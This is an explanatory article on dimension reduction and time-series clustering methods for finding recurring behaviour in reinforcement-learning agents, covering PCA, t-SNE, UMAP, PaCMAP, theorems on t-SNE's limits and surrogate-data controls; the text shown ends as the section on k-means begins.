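# Dimension reduction and time-series clustering for finding recurring behaviour in reinforcement-learning agents

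## Agents, trajectories and recurring behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to collect a higher total score in future. Such agents play video games and control robots. A trained agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can identify its habits by reading the network's weights. Researchers therefore run the agent, record what it does, and search the record for recurring behaviour.

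Researchers do much of this searching with two families of statistical methods, dimension reduction and clustering. Dimension reduction replaces a long list of measurements with a shorter one while preserving as much of the data's structure as possible. Clustering sorts items into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble items outside the group, and is called time-series clustering when the items come in time order. A clustering algorithm will nearly always return some groups, but it is harder to determine whether they correspond to anything the agent does.

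### One agent and its record

Mountain Car is a standard reinforcement-learning exercise in which a car starts in a valley between two hills and has to reach the top of the right-hand one. Its engine is too weak to climb that hill from rest, so the car must first back up the left slope to gather speed.

At each time step the agent receives the state, which describes its situation, here the car's position and velocity. It then chooses an action, which is a push to the left or right, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) set the reward at −1 for every step and 100 for reaching the goal, so a faster climb always earns a higher total reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end.

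The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines it as a mapping from states to the probability of each available action, π(s, a). Training changes the policy to raise the expected value of the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

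A trajectory is the time-ordered record of one episode. It contains the states, the actions and, if the researcher logs it, the network's internal activity. The outputs of one network layer at one time step form an activation vector. The layer that Remman and Lekkas recorded has 64 units, so every time step adds 64 numbers to the two that describe the car. For agents that play Atari video games, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, recorded 512 numbers for each of 120,000 game states. If the network has no memory, the same input always produces the same activation vector, so the vector adds no information about the world beyond what is in the input. It is still useful because two distant states may have similar vectors if the network processes them in similar ways. In a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, the vector also contains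 some information about earlier steps.

Here is an invented Mountain Car episode, far shorter than a real one.

| Step | Where the car is | Motion | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | valley floor | at rest | right |
| 2 | low on the right slope | slow, rightward | right |
| 3 | low on the right slope | at rest | left |
| 4 | valley floor | slow, leftward | left |
| 5 | low on the left slope | fast, leftward | left |
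| 6 | high on the left slope | at rest | right |
| 7 | low on the left slope | fast, rightward | right |
| 8 | valley floor | fast, rightward | right |
| 9 | low on the right slope | fast, rightward | right |
| 10 | high on the right slope | slow, rightward | right, reaching the goal |

### What a reward curve leaves out

The usual evidence that an agent has learned something is a reward curve, a plot of return against training time. Ignoring the discount, the episode above earns −1 nine times and then 100, for a return of 91. If, in another episode, the car backs up the left slope straight away but moves slowly near the top and also arrives on the tenth step, the return is again 91. The return therefore doesn't distinguish the two episodes, although the trajectories show that the car wasted its first attempt on the right slope in only one of them.

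Real agents can also behave differently while earning similar returns. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeatedly trained a simulated cheetah to run, using the same algorithm and changing only the random seed. From an identical starting position, one well-performing policy opened with a small hop, another walked, and another made a medium hop that turned into a larger jump. That comparison covers only 25 steps from three runs. Across 18 control tasks, standard training gave high returns but large differences between runs in the probabilities assigned to actions. A modified training method cut those differences about a hundredfold at comparable return. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, conclude that researchers should study agents much as ethologists study animals.

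### Behaviour patterns and the things they are easily confused with

A behaviour pattern is something the agent does repeatedly in similar circumstances. Remman and Lekkas use "behavior modes" for nearly the same idea, consistent tactics for particular situations. The circumstances matter as much as the repetition. "Pushes right" describes most of the invented episode but explains little of it. "Backs up the left slope when it is too slow to climb the right one" is a candidate pattern, because it includes the circumstances and further episodes could prove it wrong.

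A cluster is a group returned by an algorithm, and papers disagree on how clusters relate to behaviours. Remman and Lekkas hypothesise that the agent performs one type of behaviour within each cluster, and then check whether it does. In *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026), a method for summarising records of robots at work, each cluster defines a behaviour. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also counts each cluster as one behavioural pattern, but its results show a problem with this, because the count depends on where the clustering stops. The study compared whole trajectories by dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that lets one sequence stretch in time to match another. It then merged the closest groups step by step, and stopped at a chosen fraction of the largest merging distance. For agents that balance a pole on a cart, raising that fraction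 from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.30 reduced the average number of clusters from about 100 to 25 to 4, although the agents were unchanged.

For Mountain Car, the count stayed between three and about four at all three settings. He and colleagues attribute this to the task's few state variables and actions, but the pole-balancing task has only four state variables and two actions, so that can't be the whole explanation. Some records group in much the same way across a range of settings and others don't, and an analyst who tries only one setting can't tell which kind they have.

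The word "skill" causes a different confusion. In reinforcement learning it usually means a piece of behaviour that an agent can call up and run, and the standard formal version is the option of Sutton and colleagues. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the set of states in which the option may start;
- π, the policy the agent follows while the option runs;
- β, the probability of stopping in each state.

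Opening a door is an example of an option. The option is available only when a door is present, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. A single action is also an option, one that always lasts one step.

For Mountain Car, a "back up" option might start wherever the car is too slow to climb the right slope, push left, and stop when the car comes to rest on the left. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that an option "is not just a label". A cluster of leftward pushes only labels steps that have already happened, and it contains no rule for acting in a state outside the record. The agent may have no "back up" unit inside it either, since an ordinary policy computes its push afresh at every step. Zahavy and colleagues did interpret some clusters as options when trajectories entered and left them through clear areas, which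 give a rough initiation set I and termination condition β. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of research on building options that an agent can use, says it is still unclear what counts as a good division of behaviour over time, so there is no agreed list of true skills to score a clustering against.

Clustering an agent's states and actions may not reveal its mechanism, the computation in the network that produces the behaviour. The best-known example comes from the video game Pong, where the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that play well by using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. *Interpretable Concept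 Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports an agent that completely outplays its opponent in the normal game but cannot return the ball once the opponent is hidden. "Moves its paddle to meet the ball" is a fair description of the behaviour in normal play. But an agent that tracked the ball itself could produce the same states and actions, and clustering them would then not distinguish the two agents.

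Looking inside the network is of limited help. The earlier *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined a Pong agent that won over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Its researchers first thought the agent was luring the opponent low and then aiming high. They changed their minds after saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output, showed that the agent relied on little besides its own paddle while lining up the shot. Blüml and colleagues trust such maps less. For their Pong agents, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests an agent that attends to everything relevant, and only altering the game exposed the shortcut. Altering the game gives stronger evidence because it changes the supposed cause and shows how play responds.

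Behaviours and mechanisms do not correspond one to one. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that produce the same input–output relation with different internal structures. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that a handful of internal mechanisms produced a variety of behaviours. The 2026 networks learned from worked examples rather than reward, so the result applies to reinforcement-learning agents only by analogy. It is still a reason not to call a cluster of activation vectors a mechanism, because such a cluster shows that the network was in similar conditions at certain moments but not what it computed from them.

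### Time steps, segments and whole trajectories

Time-series clustering can group single time points, subsequences or whole series, a distinction that *Automatic Registration and Clustering of Time Series* (2020) takes from a review by Aghabozorgi and colleagues. In an agent's record, these correspond to time steps, segments (contiguous stretches of a trajectory) and trajectories. Each choice of unit divides the invented episode differently.

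Clustering time steps shows which moments are alike. In steps 2 and 9, the car is low on the right slope, moving right and pushing right, and only its speed differs. The two steps may well land in the same group, although step 2 belongs to a failed attempt and step 9 to the successful run. *Time series clustering based on the characterisation of segment typologies* (2018) notes that time-point methods can also count nearness in time as part of the similarity, which would make step 9 more similar to steps 8 and 10. *Detection and Evaluation of Clusters within Sequential Data* (Van Werde, Senen–Cerda and colleagues, 2022) instead treats two observations as similar if they follow earlier observations in similar ways. Applied to the GPS tracks of bison, this method gave clusters whose borders often ran along rivers, though the algorithm had no map.

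Manoeuvres can be found by cutting the episode wherever the push changes direction, which gives steps 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. A distance that ignores duration tends to treat the short rightward push at the start and the long one at the end as the same manoeuvre, while one that includes duration or final position treats them as different. Badly placed cuts cause errors that later grouping can't fix. For example, a segment from step 5 to step 7 would mix backing up with the run at the hill.

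When each item is a whole trajectory, the ten rows become one item, and grouping requires other episodes. An analyst might then find that some episodes include a retreat up the left slope while others, which began with enough speed, go straight to the goal. Whole trajectories are the right unit for asking which episodes were similar or which agent produced them, but not for finding where in an episode something happened. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, starts from a mixed collection of trajectories and tries to sort them by the policy that produced each.

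The terms used in papers don't reliably show what a method does. Remman and Lekkas call their method trajectory clustering, but it cuts each trajectory into pieces and then groups the pieces. Bauer and colleagues cluster short overlapping windows of time, and they call a run of consecutive windows in the same cluster a segment. Their segments are therefore a result of the clustering, whereas other methods use segments as its input.

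### The procedure in five steps

Most studies record the agent, choose a representation, reduce its dimensions, cluster the reduced data, and then interpret the clusters. The analyst's decisions at each step can change the resulting groups.

Recording trajectories involves choosing which episodes to collect and which variables to log. Remman and Lekkas started the car from 100 states spread evenly over the possible positions and velocities, although the task starts it at the bottom of the valley. Their choice gives good coverage of what the policy would do anywhere, but the size of a cluster no longer reflects how often the agent would behave that way in ordinary use.

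The representation is the set of numbers used to describe each time step. Bauer and colleagues write that this choice "determines the notion of similarity" that the later analysis depends on. They use the output of the part of the network that processes the robot's observations. He and colleagues, who assume no access to the network, use states. Units also affect similarity. In the grid that Remman and Lekkas used, position runs from −1.25 to 0.5 and velocity from −0.07 to 0.07, ranges of 1.75 and 0.14. Euclidean distance squares the differences, so without rescaling, a full-range difference in position would count about 156 times as much as a full-range difference in velocity. Steps 2 and 9 of the invented episode would then be almost indistinguishable.

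The analyst chooses a reduction method, its settings and the number of dimensions to keep. Zahavy and colleagues used t-SNE, Remman and Lekkas used PaCMAP, and Bauer and colleagues used UMAP. All three methods are designed to keep neighbouring points together. A map for a person to look at needs two or three dimensions, while input for a clustering algorithm can have more (Remman and Lekkas kept 13). Some analysts skip reduction. He and colleagues, for example, computed distances directly between sequences of states.

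To cluster data, the analyst chooses what items to group, how to measure the distance between them, and either the number of clusters, K, or a threshold that determines it, like the one that reduced 100 pole-balancing patterns to four. The analyst also decides whether neighbouring time steps should tend to share a cluster.

To interpret a cluster, researchers name the behaviour it represents, and they have to decide what evidence the name needs. Zahavy and colleagues inspected game images and coloured their maps by features such as the player's position. Bauer and colleagues arranged pictures sampled from each cluster in a grid and had a vision-language model, which takes in images and writes text, write a caption. The model captions every cluster, even if its segments have little in common, so a fluent caption is weak evidence of a behaviour pattern. Better evidence would come from testing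 the name on episodes the algorithm was not given, or from changing the circumstances in a way that ought to stop the behaviour.

In practice, analysts go back and forth between these steps. Remman and Lekkas chose the value of PaCMAP's most influential setting by drawing many maps and picking the one that separated the data most clearly while keeping the trajectories in order. This is a sensible way to get a readable map, but because the map was selected for its clear separation, that separation can't count as evidence that the agent's behaviour falls into separate kinds.

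## Dimension reduction methods and what is proved about them

### Why analysts reduce before they cluster

Clustering works only if some pairs of items are clearly closer than others. That contrast fades as the number of independent measurements grows. Suppose every time step is a list of d independent random numbers, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and variance 1. The squared distance between two such lists has an average of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d), so the standard deviation is √(2/d) times the average. This ratio is 100% for d = 2, 18% for d = 64 (the length of the activation vectors in Remman and Lekkas's Mountain Car study), and 6% for d = 512 (the length of those Zahavy and colleagues recorded). Every item is then nearly the same distance from every other. In *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) attribute the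 failure of early methods that tried to preserve raw distances to this effect. Later methods mostly preserve neighbourhoods, meaning which points are closest to which.

Network units are rarely independent, though. Remman and Lekkas found that several of their 64 units were constant or highly correlated with others. A constant unit adds nothing to any distance, and ten units that rise and fall together count the same thing ten times. Because their policy has no memory and its only inputs are position and velocity, the activation vectors also lie on a two-dimensional surface, possibly a heavily folded one. Distances on that surface need not lose contrast just because there are 64 units. Remman and Lekkas give both redundancy and loss of contrast as reasons to reduce the dimension, but redundancy is probably the better reason for their agent.

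### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the common methods and the easiest to check by hand. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. To compute these directions, the analyst subtracts each unit's average and finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together. The eigenvectors are the directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance along it.

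Here are four invented units over five time steps.

| Step | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

Units A, B, C and D have variances of 2, 8, 0 and 0.8, a total of 10.8. Unit B is always twice unit A, so one direction carries all the variance of both, which is 10. Unit D is uncorrelated with them and forms a second component with variance 0.8, and unit C contributes nothing. The first component explains 10/10.8, or 93%, of the variance, and the second explains the other 7%. One dimension is enough to explain 90% of the variance, but explaining 99% requires two.

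If unit D is active when the agent changes direction, the 90% rule discards the information about turns. Variance measures how much a unit's activity varies, which is a poor guide to how much the unit matters. Rescaling affects the result, as it does for distances. If the analyst first scales A, B and D to variance 1, the components' shares become 67% and 33%, and the 90% rule keeps both.

Remman and Lekkas used this rule to choose 13 dimensions, because the first 13 principal components explained about 99.9% of the variance, a threshold they set by trial and error. They then produced the 13 coordinates with PaCMAP, which doesn't preserve variance, so the 99.9% figure doesn't apply to the coordinates they used. If they had used PCA, the average squared distance between time steps would have changed by only about 0.1%, and a distance-based clustering would probably have given much the same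 result as it did on the raw vectors. PCA at a strict threshold removes redundant columns but doesn't restore contrast.

A course chapter from SOCR, a statistics teaching project at the University of Michigan, lists several less arbitrary rules for choosing the number of components. One is parallel analysis, which keeps only the components that explain more variance than the matching components of randomised data. For time series, how the data are randomised matters a great deal, as the random-walk results below show.

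Unlike the newer methods, PCA can only shorten or preserve distances when it drops components, so a gap between two groups on a PCA plot also exists in the full data. The groups may still look tighter than they are, because the plot omits their spread in every other direction. PCA's usual failure is to merge groups that differ along the dropped directions. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) shows ten Gaussian clusters that merge into one mass when projected onto two principal components, while t-SNE separates them.

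### t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP

The three newer methods share a basic design. Each identifies which points in the original data are close, scatters the points on a map, and then pulls close pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. The methods differ in how they define closeness and in how strongly they pull and push.

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It works as follows.

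1. For each point i, turn the distances to all other points into probabilities: p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), where the sum runs over every point except i. Near points get large shares and far points get almost none.
2. Choose the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that 2 to the power of the entropy of its probabilities equals a number the analyst sets, the perplexity. A perplexity of 30 means that the shares are as spread out as equal shares among 30 neighbours.
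3. Combine the two directions: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points.
4. Give each point a starting position yᵢ on the map and define map similarities qᵢⱼ, proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) and scaled to sum to 1.
5. Move the points downhill on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), which measures how far the map similarities are from the original ones.

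Placing two neighbours far apart (large p, small q) adds a lot to the loss, while a pair with a tiny p adds little almost wherever its points are placed. So t-SNE keeps neighbours together but only loosely determines the distances between remote groups. Because each point has its own σᵢ, t-SNE also evens out density. Moments where an agent lingers form a dense cluster in the data but spread out on the map.

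UMAP starts from a graph. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive the method from topology in *UMAP*, but the computation is simple enough to describe without topology.

1. Find each point's k nearest neighbours and note the distance ρᵢ to the nearest.
2. Give each neighbour the weight exp(−(distance − ρᵢ) / σᵢ), with σᵢ chosen so that the weights add up to log₂ k.
3. Where two points give each other weights w and w′, link them with weight w + w′ − ww′.
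4. Lay out the graph, pulling linked points together and pushing each away from a random sample of others. The layout reduces a cross-entropy, which penalises linked points that are far apart as well as unlinked points that are close together.

UMAP always gives a point's nearest neighbour weight 1, however far away it is, so even an isolated point is strongly linked to another point. The number of neighbours, k, sets the scale at which UMAP looks for structure. When McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on points scattered uniformly through a cube, which have no clusters, small values of k made random unevenness look like structure. A second setting, min-dist, controls how tightly points may pack on the map. McInnes and colleagues call it "essentially aesthetic", which is fair if the map is only a picture, but min-dist changes the density of the points, so it matters when an analyst passes the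 map coordinates to a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions.

PaCMAP comes from Wang and colleagues, and its distinctive idea is to choose three kinds of pairs.

- Neighbour pairs join each point to its nearest points. The method divides each squared distance by the product of the two points' typical distances to their fourth to sixth neighbours, so points in sparse regions get neighbours too.
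- Mid-near pairs join a point to the second closest of six points drawn at random.
- Further pairs join it to randomly drawn points that are not neighbours.

By default there are half as many mid-near pairs as neighbour pairs and twice as many further pairs. An analyst who asks for 10 neighbours per point therefore also gets 5 mid-near and 20 further pairs. If d is the squared distance between a pair on the map, Remman and Lekkas write the loss as

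w_NB Σ d/(10 + d) + w_MN Σ d/(10,000 + d) + w_FP Σ 1/(1 + d),

with one sum for each kind of pair and weights w that change on a fixed schedule during the run. The constants do most of the work. At d = 1,000 a neighbour pair has already incurred 99% of its maximum penalty, so moving it closer gains almost nothing and the pull is weak. A mid-near pair at the same distance has incurred only 9%, and with a high weight it keeps pulling across the whole map. This is how PaCMAP holds the overall layout together.

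Wang and colleagues support PaCMAP with experiments rather than theorems. On a three-dimensional scan of a mammoth skeleton, t-SNE split the skeleton into false clusters and UMAP did not preserve its overall shape well, while PaCMAP seemed to preserve both the toes and the overall shape. On images of handwritten digits, which do fall into groups, UMAP did particularly well and PaCMAP was comparable.

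| Method | Main settings | What it keeps | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | number of components | distances along high-variance directions | shortens distances along dropped directions |
| t-SNE | perplexity | which points are neighbours | gaps between groups, density, far outliers |
| UMAP | number of neighbours, min-dist | which points are neighbours | gaps between groups, density, far outliers |
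| PaCMAP | number of neighbours, two pair ratios | neighbours and rough overall layout | density, exact distances |

Trajectories are difficult for these methods because they are closer to strands than to clouds. Wang and colleagues describe work by Böhm and colleagues (2020), which found that strong attraction tends to preserve continuous shapes and strong repulsion tends to break them into separate clusters. UMAP behaves like t-SNE with more attraction, so whether an episode appears on the map as one strand or several clusters depends partly on the method. Neighbour lists can also mislead when an agent moves slowly, because the ten nearest points to a time step may be the five steps before it and the five after. The map then reflects which episode each step came from more than it reflects similarities between steps in different episodes.

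### The theorems on t-SNE

Mathematicians have studied t-SNE more closely than its successors. Some of their results guarantee that it shows real clusters and others that its clusters can't be trusted, which seems contradictory at first.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analyse the opening phase of the algorithm, called early exaggeration, in which the software multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a factor α (12 in a widely used version) to strengthen the pull between neighbours. They make three assumptions:

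- The data are clustered, in the sense that every pair of points in the same cluster has pᵢⱼ of at least 1/(10n × the cluster's size).
- The product of α, the step size h and each point's total similarity to its own cluster lies between 1/100 and 9/10.
- All points start in a tiny square, within 0.01 of the centre in each direction.

Under these assumptions, each cluster on the map shrinks exponentially fast until its diameter is at most a constant times h(α × its points' similarity to other clusters + 1/n). The cluster becomes a very small ball if similarity across clusters is nearly zero, but otherwise the bound is too loose to be informative.

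The theorem does not rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely from a random start, but Arora and colleagues note the gap and prove a stronger result under stricter conditions. Within each cluster, no squared distance may fall below b/(1 + γ), where b is the cluster's typical squared distance and γ measures how uneven the distances are, and each point must have at least 51% of its cluster within squared distance b. Squared distances between two clusters must be at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their b values. No cluster may be very small. Under these conditions, with high probability, t-SNE places every point at least twice as far from points in other clusters as from points in its own.

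An agent's time steps will often fail both distance conditions. Consecutive steps are usually much closer together than typical members of the same cluster. If they are a tenth of the typical distance apart, γ must be at least 99, and with 1,000 points the second condition then requires distances between clusters to be about 26 times the typical distance within them. An agent that moves smoothly from one behaviour to the next violates this condition, because the adjacent steps on either side of the change are very close together. The guarantee is more likely to apply when the items are whole trajectories, or when the representation jumps as the behaviour changes.

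t-SNE can fail even on points along a single line. Linderman and Steinerberger ran a standard implementation on such points in three dimensions. The random starting positions left the line tangled, and the algorithm could not untangle it. When they set the exaggeration factor α to about a tenth of the number of points and the step size to about 1, the early phase recovered the line.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses a short piece of algebra to answer the opposite question, what a clustered map implies about the data. Suppose a point has two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4, and 2σ² = 1. The nearer neighbour gets e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or 95%, of the weight. Adding 100 to both squared distances multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e⁻¹⁰⁰, which cancels, so the share is still 95%. t-SNE therefore treats the two cases identically, even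 though the second neighbour is twice as far away as the first in the original case and only 1.5% further away after the addition.

Adding a constant to all squared distances between n points is always possible if the points may occupy up to n − 1 dimensions. Bergam and colleagues use this to construct an "impostor" for any data set. They measure clustering by the silhouette score, which is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is 1 for perfect clusters and 0 for no separation. For any data set with a positive score, and any fraction of that score, an impostor exists with exactly that lower score and the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A map with two perfect clusters can therefore come from data in which every point is almost equally far from every other. In a test on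 real data from 2,638 blood cells, the impostor data had far weaker clusters but gave an almost indistinguishable map.

The same algebra makes t-SNE's maps unstable. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1%, and t-SNE produced strikingly different maps depending on the change. Data this close to equidistant can yield any map that t-SNE can produce.

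Two further constructions show that t-SNE can hide structure in the data. The first adds a single "poison" point at the average of all the others. In high dimensions, the average is nearer to most points than they are to one another, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every point and takes up much of the similarity that t-SNE would otherwise assign to other pairs. The exact theorem, which is for perplexity 1, shows that adding the point gives a clustered data set (silhouette 0.42) and a completely unclustered one the same possible maps. In an experiment with 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, adding one such point made the clusters disappear from the map.

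The second concerns outliers. Because each point's probabilities add up to 1, even a very remote point is attracted to the rest with at least a fixed strength, so the map can't place it far away. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large n and any data, the gap between one point and the others is at most about 3.3 times the others' diameter (or 3.3 map units, if that diameter is below 1). In practice the gap seldom exceeded 0.2. On 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. An analyst looking for an agent's rare failures can't therefore rely on finding them at the edge of a t-SNE map.

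The positive and negative theorems are compatible, partly because they concern different implications. Linderman and Steinerberger, and Arora and colleagues, prove that certain clustered data give clustered maps, while Bergam and colleagues prove that a clustered map can also come from data that are not strongly clustered. The poison point does not contradict the guarantees either, because at perplexity 1 it reduces the similarity between members of the same cluster to zero, which violates Linderman and Steinerberger's first assumption.

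The word "clustered" also has two meanings. Linderman and Steinerberger define it by the similarities pᵢⱼ, and an impostor has the same similarities as the original, so by their definition it is equally clustered. The result of Arora and colleagues also covers data with very little contrast. It applies to Gaussian clusters in d dimensions whose centres are separated by roughly d^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 10,000 and centres 30 apart, two points in different clusters are only about 2% further apart than two points in the same one. Whether t-SNE should draw these as separate islands depends on what the analyst wants to know. The points did come from two sources, and t-SNE filters out much of the noise to show this. But the width of the gap on the map doesn't measure how different the sources are, so for an agent the islands might be two kinds of behaviour or two barely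 different versions of one.

Changing the method only partly avoids these problems. When Bergam and colleagues applied PCA before t-SNE, the exact invariance disappeared, but data sets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar maps. UMAP was less sensitive to a single poison point, but like t-SNE it exaggerated the impostor's clusters, and it tended to put outliers deep inside clusters. Bergam and colleagues also cite a more general theorem by Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2026) that any method that reduces data to a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

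### Oscillations that come from smoothness

None of these theorems uses the order of the data points. In most tasks, though, an agent's state changes only slightly from one step to the next. With such data, even PCA can produce striking patterns unrelated to the agent.

The clearest case is a random walk, in which each position equals the last one plus random noise. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the result of PCA on a walk of n steps when the number of dimensions is much larger than n. Because the differences between successive positions are pure noise, the matrix of similarities between time steps is the inverse of a matrix that takes second differences, with 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side. The second difference of a cosine is a multiple of the same cosine, so component k follows cos(πkt/n)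 over time t. Its share of the variance is 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

So a process with no rhythm yields smooth waves, and the first two explain about three quarters of the variance. Plotting the second against the first gives an arch, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Simulated walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely. The waves remain when the walk has momentum or a pull back towards the centre, although the share of variance each one explains changes.

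The theorem requires more dimensions than time steps, but most agent records, including that of Zahavy and colleagues, have more steps than dimensions. It could apply to a short episode of a large network, provided the units vary in enough independent directions. Oscillating components also arise outside the theorem's conditions. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023), which shows that they also come from signals that are merely smooth in time or space, or shifted relative to one another. PCA needs only a few slow waves to describe most of a smooth signal, whatever produced it. Many different data sets therefore share nearly the same components, so the components can't identify the process that produced the data.

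*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which time shifts make PCA find two components when there is only one signal. Suppose many neurons all produce the same bump-shaped response z(t), but neuron i produces it with a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is then approximately z(t) + τᵢz′(t), where z′ is the rate of change of z. PCA finds one component shaped like z and another shaped like z′, which is positive and then negative. Plotted against each other, the two components trace a loop. Units in a recurrent network that respond to the same event with different delays would give the same result, as would repeated episodes in which the agent performs one manoeuvre slightly earlier or later.

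Phantom oscillations follow a recognisable pattern in which each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance, according to the summary of Shinn in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024). That paper studied a neural network trained on nuclear physics and found periodic patterns in the principal components. It argued that these patterns were real because they had features that noise would not produce, such as a split between even and odd proton numbers.

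The cosine formula suggests another way to check whether an oscillation in an agent's behaviour is real. Component k of a random walk has a period of 2n/k steps, where n is the length of the record, so halving the record halves the period. Mountain Car is a good test case because the car really does swing back and forth. The period of that swing depends on the slope and the engine, so it shouldn't change when the analyst uses a shorter stretch of the record.

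### A surrogate control for an agent

A more general safeguard is to run the same analysis on surrogate data, which are artificial records that resemble the real one but lack the structure in question. If the surrogates produce equally clear waves or clusters, the real result is not evidence of that structure.

The hard part is deciding which properties of the data the surrogates should keep. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard*, a forum post about random walks and PCA of network activations, suggests resampling the data to break its correlations and comparing the eigenvalues. For time series, shuffling the time steps is too weak a test, because it destroys smoothness along with everything else, and even a random walk would easily pass. Neuroscientists faced a similar problem in debating whether rotating patterns in brain activity were artefacts of a method called jPCA. *Neuronal travelling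 waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* reports that researchers found the early shuffling procedures inadequate and replaced them with more elaborate ones that preserved more of the data's structure.

There are several better choices, and each answers a different question.

Surrogates used to test for an oscillation should be smooth but have no preferred rhythm. *Monte Carlo SSA Detecting irregular oscillations in the presence of coloured noise* describes such a test for a related method. It compares the components of the data with those of "coloured" noise, which varies more slowly than pure noise. To make surrogates for an agent, the analyst could model each unit's next value as a fixed positive fraction of its present value plus noise, estimate the fractions from the record, and give the noise the same correlations between units as the model's errors.

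To test for clusters, the surrogates should also match the data's distribution of values, since many network units output zero most of the time. The iterative amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (IAAFT) scrambles the timing of a signal's component waves while preserving its distribution of values and its autocorrelation, which is how closely the signal resembles itself a few steps later. *Causal interactions between amplitude correlation and phase coupling in cortical networks* used 100 such surrogates for each interval of brain recordings. IAAFT is unsuitable for detecting an oscillation because it preserves the strength of every frequency, including that of a real oscillation. Scrambling each unit separately also breaks the links between units, so any network with correlated units will look different from its surrogates.

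To test whether longer sequences matter, the analyst can cut the record into blocks and shuffle the blocks. This leaves short movements intact but destroys their order. *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* uses this as one of its three kinds of surrogate.

In each case the analyst should build surrogates episode by episode, with the same lengths as the originals, because joining episodes end to end creates jumps that a clustering algorithm may pick up. The analyst then runs the whole procedure on every surrogate with the same settings, including perplexity or number of neighbours, and compares one measure chosen in advance, such as the silhouette score or the variance explained by the first two components. If the surrogates describe the record correctly in every other respect, the real record would score higher than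 all of 99 surrogates by chance with probability 1 in 100.

Researchers who work with agents can also generate controls that are hard to obtain from animals. They can use the same simulator to run a policy that takes random actions, smoothed to change as slowly as the trained agent's. Its trajectories obey the same physics but contain no learned behaviour. They can also feed the recorded states to an untrained network of the same architecture and map its activation vectors. If the same islands appear on that map, they come from the states and the architecture rather than from training.

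## Algorithms for clustering over time and their formal limits

The most common clustering algorithms come from general statistics and ignore time. Others compare whole sequences or model the switches between activities.

### Three general-purpose methods

K-means searches for K centres μ₁, …, μ_K that minimise the total squared distance from each data point to the centre of its cluster, Σₖ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖², where i runs over the points in cluster k. It starts from K trial centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. No round can raise the total, so the procedure always stops, though sometimes at a poor solution. Analysts therefore run it from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest total.

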